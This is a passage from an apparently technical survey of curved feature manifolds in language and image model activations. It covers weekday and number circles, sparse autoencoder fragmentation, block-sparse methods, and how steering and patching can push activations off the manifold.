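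The activation manifold of a layer contains all these sums, so it usually has more dimensions than any single feature manifold. Suppose an activation is the sum of a point on a circle for the weekday, a point on a curve for the year, and multiples of three ordinary directions. Five numbers then determine the activation, one for each term, although the circle alone spans two dimensions of the space and a winding curve could span more.

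Showing that a feature needs several dimensions doesn't show that it is curved. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that don't occur together. They suggest latitude and longitude as an example of the first kind and dog breed as an example of the second. A circle is irreducible because, under any rotation, one coordinate fixes the other up to its sign. A filled disc is flat, but it is also irreducible, because a large value of one coordinate limits the other to small values.

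Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for curved, low-dimensional structures that activations appear to lie on, with the working assumption that these structures meet the strict mathematical definition.

### Dimension from layer to layer

The first such measurements covered whole activation manifolds. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied the two-neighbour method to image classifiers in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019) and found that the estimated dimension rose over the first layers, then fell towards the output. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer were more accurate on test images. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in transformers trained on proteins and on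 images. After the fall, the dimension stayed roughly constant or formed a second, lower peak.

Estimated dimension rises through the early layers and falls through the later ones, usually interpreted as early layers computing many properties of the input and later layers discarding those no longer needed. The fall could be real, but in an ordinary feedforward classifier the rise can't be. Each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's, and a function can raise the dimension of a set only by stretching some distances without limit, which these layers don't do. The early layers may instead enlarge variations that were previously too small for the estimator to detect at the distance between samples. Schulte and Rügamer's objection that such estimates do not track changes in the true dimension is a reason for caution about the fall too.

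*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* tests the input embeddings of language models by counting the tokens within a distance r of a given token as r increases. On a manifold with noise, the count grows quickly at first and more slowly once r exceeds the size of the noise. Growth that then speeds up again fits neither a manifold nor a manifold with noise, and the test often rejected both possibilities for several open models.

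This result rules out a single smooth manifold for the whole vocabulary, which the linear hypothesis doesn't predict anyway. Feature manifolds remain possible, because the twelve month names could lie on a circle even if the vocabulary as a whole is irregular.

### Days, years and character counts

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for curved features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a large set. Each latent has a fixed direction, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of these directions, weighted by how active each latent is. The researchers grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the results along their main axes.

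In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found a group of features that arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and other groups that did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. The weekday group was also closer to irreducible than typical groups. They found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B too, and report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht and others, 2026) instead finds that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition.

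*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, describes the most detailed case of a network computing with a curve. A language model that continues a text with fixed line lengths has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, rotate this whole curve relative to a similar one for the line width, and the two align when the end of the line is near.

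Some ordered quantities do not form such a curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single axis accounts for over 90% of the variance for brackets and table columns in three models, so those curves are nearly straight. Numeric magnitude spreads over four or five dimensions without forming a clean manifold, although a linear readout can recover it.

### Distances along a curve

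If a network places the values of a concept on a curve, distances along the curve might reflect how different the values are. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give conditions under which this holds in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, and assume that each value maps continuously to a unit vector. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between their vectors is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

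The result follows in three steps:

1. Two unit vectors whose angle has cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart.
2. When d is small, c ≈ 1 + g′(0)d², so the two vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) · d apart.
3. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any path along the feature manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the matching path through the concept's values.

Straight-line distances in activation space need not be proportional to differences in the concept, but distances along the manifold are.

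Modell and colleagues estimated distances along the curves formed by dates and colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model and by years in GPT-2. They did this by linking neighbouring points and adding up the links. For dates, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, treating the year as a circle. The evidence for colours was weaker. The years were in almost perfect order along their curve but unevenly spaced. The correlation was 0.99 when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909.

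The logarithmic scale was chosen after an even scale failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than its correlation suggests. The dates and colours also matched simple distances only after projection onto a few main axes, and the discarded axes often showed clear structure.

Modell and colleagues also suggest why a network would represent a one-dimensional concept as a curve through extra dimensions. The next layer begins with linear operations on the activation, and if the seven days lay on a straight line, a linear score could be highest only for the first or the last day. On a circle, it can be highest for any day. A score along Wednesday's direction, for example, is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for its neighbours and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday alone. More bends in the curve allow sharper distinctions and more complicated functions.

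### Seven points or a ring?

A smooth curve through seven weekday points gives little evidence about the space between them. Engels and colleagues found that earlier times of day shift a weekday's activation towards the previous day and later times towards the next, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether it does in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

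They first measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Earlier research had found that activations from real inputs tend to lie where such changes have little effect. Around the weekday circle, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and these low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The arcs between the days were much more sensitive, as expected where real inputs don't produce activations.

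They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps:

- **Clock times** moved activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.
- **Uncertainty** between two days mostly moved activations along the spokes and not from one day towards the other.
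- **Ordinary web text**, in nearly 50,000 excerpts that each ended in a weekday, produced seven clusters with empty space between them.

If the feature consists of seven exact points, it is reducible under a literal reading of Engels and colleagues' definition, because a line can pass through two of the points and miss the other five. Their practical test uses softer measures, and a ring of clusters can pass it. The finding does not necessarily apply to character counts or years, which have many more values with much smaller gaps between them.

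### Comparing numbers along a line

A network may use only part of a curve in its activations. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B picks the larger of two numbers. The model makes no errors on pairs of different two-digit numbers, and its activations for numbers lie on a curve. To find out which part of the curve the model uses, they ran it on one pair, such as 60 and 10, and copied one component of its activation into a run on another pair, such as 3 and 10. If that component carried the size of the first number, the model should treat the first number as the larger and answer "3".

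A single direction was enough to cause this in 94% of new examples with two-digit numbers. Hindupur and colleagues traced the rest of the calculation as follows:

1. At each number, the activation's position along one direction increases with the number's size.
2. An attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where it lies along a nearly perpendicular direction. Together, the two sizes give a point in a plane within the model's 3,584-dimensional space.
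3. A straight line in this plane separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the pairs whose second is larger.
4. Neurons in one layer compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next combine these results into a single answer. Twelve neurons do much of this work.

The experiments show that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary for producing it. For some steps, the researchers found the direction by searching for one that changes the answer, which can turn up a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. When they searched with only 16 examples, the resulting direction worked on all 16 but on just 69% of new examples, so they used 128 instead. The later evidence from individual neurons makes a shortcut less likely.

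A much smaller network shows why a model might need a curve and still compare numbers along a line. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence. Write E_k for the vector of the number k. The model's attention scores are inner products of these vectors, so when the current number k is smaller than an earlier maximum m, the model has to satisfy

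E_k·E_m > E_k·E_k.

This forces larger numbers to have longer vectors. The solution with the smallest total squared length puts all the vectors on one ray. But the model must also output which number it has selected, and a linear readout without constant terms gives the same answer for every point on a ray, so the vectors need a second component.

After training, the first principal axis contained 70% of the variance and encoded the numbers' order, while the remainder was curved and encoded their identity. Replacing only the remainder made the model name the substitute number at 92% of the relevant positions and hardly changed which token it selected. Replacing only the order component changed the selection as expected at 40% of positions and almost never changed the name. The separation is imperfect, especially for numbers close together. The task doesn't require the remainder to curve,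 because a straight line that misses the origin would also make the numbers distinguishable.

### Why a sparse autoencoder tiles a circle

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that features are directions, so they tend to break curves into pieces. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active latents. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can rebuild any point on a circle exactly, but nearly every point needs two of them. The autoencoder can instead use many latents and activate only the one closest to each point.

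Suppose n latents point in evenly spaced directions from the centre of a circle with radius 1. A point at an angle φ from the nearest latent has its best reconstruction at cos φ along that latent's direction, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. Since φ ranges evenly from −π/n to π/n, the mean squared error is

½ · [1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)],

which is close to π²/(3n²) when n is large.

| Latents, one active at a time | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
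|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 18% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

If the penalty is 0.1 per active latent, exact reconstruction with two active latents has a total loss of 0.2. Six evenly spaced latents, with only one active at a time, have a slightly lower loss of 0.19. Adding more latents keeps lowering the error without raising the penalty. Someone who inspects the latents one by one sees separate detectors for parts of the circle and may not notice the circle itself.

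Tiling could also use up latents that rarer concepts need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this trade-off in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the error on a feature manifold with n latents falls as 1/n^β. If β is less than α, the best allocation keeps adding latents to the common manifolds, and the share of latents that represent new features shrinks towards zero as the autoencoder grows. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and α was 0.5, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

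The calculation for the circle suggests that simple curves aren't the main danger, because the error there falls as 1/n², giving a β of 2, well above 0.5. On a d-dimensional manifold, each latent covers a patch whose width shrinks as 1/n^(1/d), so β is about 2/d. With α = 0.5, the problem would begin only above four dimensions. This estimate assumes that one latent is active at a time. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, some artificial manifolds took up thousands of latents. But when points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not tile the manifold, and the error soon stopped falling. Nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of features in large models, so the researchers leave open whether real autoencoders waste latents on tiling.

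### Fragments and blocks

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a feature manifold. In capture, one small group of latents spans the whole manifold, and the same group is active at every point. In shattering, different latents cover different parts with little overlap. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active and no small group is sufficient. On artificial mixtures of known shapes, capture was best when about four latents could be active at once and worse with fewer or more.

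They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and none captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving with more latents, well past the number a compact solution would need, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

Recovering a manifold from such fragments requires finding out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents switch on together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one switches on. The model correctly grouped the latents for colours, days and temperature. Grouping them by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues did to find their circles, did not give the correct groups, though the test used only three latents per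 concept. The model also revealed an unexpected manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

Block-sparse methods are designed to prevent this fragmentation. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups latents into blocks and limits the number of active blocks. Latents in an active block can take any value, positive or negative, so a block of two can represent a whole circle. The length of a block's contribution shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which value the concept has.

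On artificial data made by summing known manifolds, three versions of this method recovered 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data matched the method's assumptions, so this result mainly confirms that the method works when those assumptions hold.

Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe activations of DINOv3, an image model, to a fixed accuracy. Grouping latents into blocks saves bits partly because there are fewer active units to identify. Specifying which 10 of 10,000 three-dimensional blocks are active takes about 111 bits, while specifying which 30 of 30,000 separate latents are active takes about 338. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

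In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, researchers had long known of separate neurons that detect curves in an image at different orientations. A single block, which is a flat subspace, covered all the orientations. As the orientation made one full turn, the block's contribution went around one circle once, a second circle twice and a third three times, and these motions accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. The second circle has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, which explains why some of the neurons respond equally to both. The block's success shows that concepts need several dimensions, but because the block itself is flat, the curvature is visible only in how the activations are distributed inside it.

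### Curvature and correlated features

Circles with faster circles on top of them also appear in much simpler models, where their origin is clear. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, study word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The inner product of two word vectors approximates the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that for two months this depends only on the time between them. Each row of the 12 by 12 table of inner products is then the previous row shifted by one place. The principal axes of such a table are always sines and cosines, so a month at angle θ in the year has the coordinates

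(a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, a₃cos 3θ, …).

The first pair forms the circle, and the later pairs add ripples. In text, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time, so the amplitudes a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on decrease. Years don't repeat, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples for them. The predicted shapes closely match those in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a sphere that language models form for objects in the night sky.

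The month circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the seasons, and there are enough of these words to determine the positions of the months.

On this account, the circle could be a by-product of twelve separate features with correlated meanings. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how that happens. They trained a small autoencoder to record which of 10,000 words appear in a passage, using only 1,000 dimensions. Each word is a yes-or-no feature with its own direction, but the directions for the months formed a circle, because overlaps between words that often occur together help the autoencoder reconstruct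 them. In a simpler version with twelve features, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle to fit them into fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they were perpendicular.

Correlations can't explain every case. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to output the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, yet the network arranged them as a map. Accuracy was 93% when they kept only the map coordinates and fell to 22% when they removed only those coordinates. They call such features value-coding, because the network represents a quantity that its task requires. The months in the autoencoder are presence-coding, because each direction only marks whether a word is present.

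In language models, the best evidence for value-coding comes from character counts, where the model uses the curve in its computation. Weekdays look more like presence-coding. Their activations form seven spokes with empty space between them, which is close to the linear hypothesis's prediction of seven rays along which only the strength varies. Correlations in the training text can explain why these rays form a circle. The activations are curved in both cases, but for weekdays the curve need not mean that the model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

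The ripples can be used to test other concepts. Suppose an activation contains the features for January and March, which are 60° apart on the first circle. Their sum points at February and is 1.73 times as long as either one, so on the first circle alone, the two months together look the same as a strong February. On the second circle, the sum also points at February but is only as long as either one, and on the third the two months cancel out. If months are presence-coding, passages about both January and March should produce this pattern. If the model instead represents a single time of year, the activation should stay on the curve, with the three circles in their usual proportions.

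## Interventions that leave the activation manifold

Researchers often test what activations encode by changing them while the network runs and observing the output. In steering, they usually add a fixed vector to a layer's activations. In activation patching, they copy part of the activations from one run into another.

Editing an activation may give the later layers a state that no real input produces. Training adjusted those layers only on activations computed from real data, just as it constrains an image classifier only near real images. As with an off-manifold image, it is therefore unclear whether the output reflects how the network normally works or only how it extrapolates.

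### The straight line between two weekdays

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or 3 × 360°/7 ≈ 154°. Linear steering from Monday to Thursday follows the straight line

(1 − t)·Monday + t·Thursday, with t rising from 0 to 1.

The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is only cos 77° ≈ 0.22 times as far from the centre as a real weekday.

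Along this line, the score for Wednesday's direction rises steadily from −0.22 at Monday to 0.62 at Thursday, so it never reaches the 0.8 threshold for identifying Wednesday. Tuesday's score never reaches its threshold either. On the circular path, both scores reach 1 in turn. The problem is much smaller for neighbouring days, because the midpoint between them is still 0.90 of the circle's radius from the centre.

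Transformers rescale each activation before using it. If the circle made up the whole activation, this would restore the midpoint to full length. In practice, many other features contribute to the activation's length, so rescaling does little to restore the midpoint.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each task, they fitted two curves:

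1. For the activation manifold, they reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 principal axes, averaged those with the same correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.
2. For what they call the behaviour manifold, they averaged the model's output probabilities in the same way, took square roots and fitted a second curve. The probabilities covered the possible answers, plus one class for all other words.

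They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. On the curved path, probability moved through the days in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single answer.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues compared each output distribution p with the closest distribution q on the behaviour manifold, using the distance

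−log Σ √(p_i q_i).

This distance is zero if p and q are identical. If p is split evenly between Monday and Thursday and q puts all its probability on Monday, the distance is −log √½ ≈ 0.35. The energy of a path is the sum of the distances along it, and a lower energy means more natural outputs.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
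| Energy, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Correlation with distances between outputs, straight lines | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with distances between outputs, along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Manifold steering lowered the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average. The paper defines energy as an average over the path, but the reported values are more likely sums over the 50 points. An average of 13.49, the value for ages, would mean an overlap between p and q of about one in a million. If the values are sums, the average distance for ages is 0.27.

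Part of the curve's advantage comes from the design because, unlike the straight line, the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we would expect natural outputs. Straight segments from each day's average to the next would pass through the same points, so comparing them with the smooth curve would show whether the curvature itself matters.

The fitted curve may also pass through regions with no data. Gupta and colleagues found empty space between the weekdays at layer 2 of the same model. If layer 28 is similar, most of the weekday curve is also off the activation manifold, though closer to it than the straight line is.

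### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour manifold and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce the outputs along it. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation manifold. The R² was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

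This is evidence that the curve matters to the output, since the optimiser was targeting a path of outputs rather than the curve. But the optimiser searched only 32 principal axes of the natural activations, which excludes most ways of leaving the data. The R² also covers only the directions in which the curve extends, so it would not measure any detour in other directions.

In the first of two further tests on different kinds of concept, a language model read a random walk over a 5 by 5 grid of arbitrary words, and its activations formed a surface. Steering along one coordinate of the surface moved the model's predictions along the grid's rows and barely affected the columns.

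In the second, a small video model predicted frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path, the decoded frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while frames along the curved path showed it moving smoothly uphill. The frames are better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between activation and behaviour distances. The researchers computed this model's "behaviour" from the distances between its activations and the average activation for each position, so the two were bound to be related.

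All these concepts have a simple, known arrangement, and in the language tasks the answer is a single word that names the concept's value. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to refusal or sycophancy, where nobody knows the right curve and the effect spans many words.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, avoid having to label each prompt or choose between a circle and a line in advance. They train an encoder so that distances between encoded activations match distances between the model's outputs, then look for paths that are short by the encoder's measure of distance. Compared with the earlier methods, their method lowered the energy 12-fold for weekdays and 2.4-fold for months but raised it for letters and ages. The comparison is uneven because their method replaces all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the others replace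 only a 64-dimensional part. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

### Leaving a curve without leaving the manifold

A path can leave one concept's curve and still pass through states that the model reaches naturally. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the same mean and spread as that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay on a curve.

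Linear steering from 300 towards 700 moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that linear steering pushes activations off the manifold.

Linear steering may have moved the activation to a different part of a larger manifold, one with coordinates for both mean and spread. Their other results show that the model also produces wide distributions without steering. When the source switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions became more spread out for about 300 tokens. The added spread under steering would still be an unwanted side effect, but it wouldn't require an unnatural state.

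The widening isn't inevitable either. Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, and then normalising gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. The steering was in the last layer, where the output scores are linear in the activation apart from a final rescaling. The widening must therefore come from that rescaling or from scores that don't exactly follow a normal distribution.

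### Why strong steering damages the output

Steering a model hard towards a concept tends to make its text incoherent. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to activations leaving the manifold. They prepared pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the target concept and the other its opposite. They define preference as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and utility as the log-odds that the model gives either answer instead of anything else.

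In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose steadily with the steering strength m and then flattened, while utility was highest near m = 0 and declined on both sides. Xu and colleagues explain both curves with a "validity" factor D, which falls as the activation moves away from the manifold:

- preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + b
- utility = β′·D(m) + b′
- D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

For example, when m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = ½, D falls from 1 to 0.71 to 0.24 as m goes from 0 to 2 to 8. The product m·D(m) rises from 0 to 1.41 to 1.94 but never exceeds 2. Once m is large, steering harder adds almost nothing to preference but continues to reduce utility.

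The formulas fit the measurements well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but they are flexible. The preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and the utility formula has eight, because m₀, L and p have separate values for positive and negative m. Xu and colleagues also assume the manifold instead of measuring the distance to it, so any other cause of gradual damage would fit as well. Utility may fall even when the text stays coherent, because a model that words its answer differently gives less probability to the two prepared answers.

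### Patching and hidden pathways

Patching can produce new combinations of activation values, although it seems safer than steering because each value comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is √2·r from the centre. Patching is guaranteed to stay within a region only if the region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

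In language models, they also found that adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching a learned subspace all produced activations whose distribution differed from the natural one. This difference doesn't by itself invalidate such experiments. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then v has no effect on what that layer computes.

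An edit is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which the score for class A is the sum of three ReLU units. Natural members of A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the difference between the class averages to one member of class B gives it a positive score, but only because the edit activates the third unit. An experimenter would see the expected change from B to A and could wrongly conclude that the edit worked through the normal mechanism.

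Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, a context signal of 0.8 moves the edited activation into a third class, although it doesn't change the class of any natural input.

Grant and colleagues add a training penalty when learning which subspace to patch, to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched distribution closer to the natural one without making the patches less effective. On artificial data, subspaces learned with the penalty also worked better on classes that were not used to fit them.

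An average of natural states is not always a natural state. The average of the seven weekdays is the centre of the circle, which is farther from the nearest weekday than the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is. Grant and colleagues also consider projecting edited activations onto the convex hull of a class, the set of all weighted averages of its members. The convex hull of a circle is the whole disc, so this projection would leave the midpoint unchanged.

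Experiments that remove a component have a similar problem, because they must replace it with another value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, a common choice, is an arbitrary value for the model. It lists alternatives, including the component's average value and its value on another input. On the weekday circle, zero and the average are the same unnatural point. A value from another input is natural on its own but may not fit the rest of the activation.

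Even a natural-looking patch may not produce the states needed to test a proposed mechanism. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines cases where one component should change the effect of another. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching both components together made the predicted interaction over ten times more visible than patching one at a time.

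### Linear features lie in their own tangent space

The geometry of real activations can also help separate straight features from curved ones. Suppose an activation is

h = 3c + 2u,

where c is the direction of a concept that can vary in strength, and u is a point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, in a plane perpendicular to c. Changing the concept's strength moves h along c, so c is a tangent direction. Moving around the circle changes h at right angles to u, so u is a normal direction. The tangent part of h is therefore 3c, and the normal part is 2u.

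*How to track your tangent space* uses this to split an activation h into tangent and normal parts without first identifying its features. The normal part is the component of h, measured from the origin, that doesn't point along the manifold. A nonzero normal part doesn't mean that h has left the manifold, since h is a real activation.

The split is only a heuristic. If the circle's centre is not at the origin, some of the curved feature can appear in the tangent part. If the strength of a circular feature varies, u also becomes a tangent direction, and the whole feature counts as linear. This could happen with the weekday spokes found by Gupta and colleagues, because activations vary along each spoke.

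The researchers first tested the method on a small network with 16-dimensional activations. The network had to add numbers modulo 53 and reproduce eight other numbers, most of them zero. It used two circles, which occupied four dimensions, for the addition and a separate eight-dimensional subspace for the other numbers.

- **Tangent part only:** the network still reproduced the eight numbers almost perfectly, but its additions were no better than chance.
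- **Normal part only:** addition still worked perfectly, but the network could no longer reproduce the eight numbers properly.

This confirms that the method works in favourable conditions. The circles were almost perfect, and the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart, unlike a language model with superposition. Estimating the tangent space by carrying the directions between similar inputs forward through the network worked well, while fitting a flat space to neighbouring activations gave a noisier split.

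### Reading activations with the J-lens

For language models, the researchers needed a way to read the two parts. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change to an activation h at one layer and word position t changes the final layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. The lens works in three steps:

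1. Average the Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over many positions and 1,000 prompts, to get one matrix J for the layer.
2. Multiply an activation h by J.
3. Convert the result to word scores with the model's own output layer.

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across contexts. The older logit lens skips the first two steps and applies the output layer directly, which often fails in earlier layers because they represent information differently from the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the J-lens imperfect because, for example, it covers only single-token concepts and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

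*How to track your tangent space* applied the J-lens to the tangent and normal parts of activations in three models. Six sets of tests measured how highly the lens ranked the expected word:

| Tests | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, typos, associations | Tangent part better than whole activation | Tangent part better | Tangent part better |
| Poetry | Tangent part about equal | Tangent part about equal | Tangent part about equal |
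| Arithmetic | Tangent part better | Normal part better | Both parts worse |

The sixth set required chains of facts, and its results differed between models, though the tangent part again did better in Qwen. So the tangent part contains most of what the lens can read, and removing the normal part often removes noise. But in arithmetic the normal part can contain needed information, which is expected if a model represents numbers on curves.

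### Is the off-manifold signal noise?

Given these results, the researchers restricted the lens itself to the manifold by removing the normal part of every Jacobian before averaging, rather than projecting the activation. The restricted lens performed substantially worse than the original, while a lens made from only the normal parts retained much of the original's ability.

They attribute this to tangent directions differing from one activation to the next, so that their contributions can cancel when averaged. At single activations, the tangent parts were about as large as expected from their number of dimensions. In the middle and later layers, averaging shrank them much more than it shrank the whole Jacobian.

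Sparse features suggest another reason. Suppose a concept with direction c is active in 1% of inputs, and adding it always shifts the final activation by w. The full average maps c to w. But c is a tangent direction only where the concept is active, so the restricted average maps c to only about 0.01w, ignoring overlaps with other features. The remaining 0.99w comes from the normal part. This contribution is meaningful because adding the concept to an activation that lacks it can produce an activation that occurs naturally for other inputs.

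The normal part of the Jacobian is even less reliable as evidence because, as with input gradients, the model's behaviour on the activation manifold does not determine it. In trained models, limited capacity and regularisation presumably constrain the normal part, which would explain why it is informative.

The problem disappears if activations are not confined to a thin manifold. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider activations that follow a normal distribution and vary in every direction. If f(h) is the average later output of the final layer, the averaged Jacobian equals

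Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹,

which is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. The data then determine the whole matrix. If activations never vary in some direction, Cov(h) has no inverse and the data set no slope there, although the network still has one. Real activations probably fall between these cases, with a little variation in many directions. Yan and colleagues estimate that in Qwen3-8B the errors from curvature and from non-normal activations both shrink towards the final layers.

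Researchers can check a reading directly by editing the activation and observing the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an edit that swaps an activation's components along the lens directions for two words. If the output changes accordingly, the directions affect what the model does. But the swap can create an unnatural combination, so it needs the same checks for hidden pathways as any other patch.
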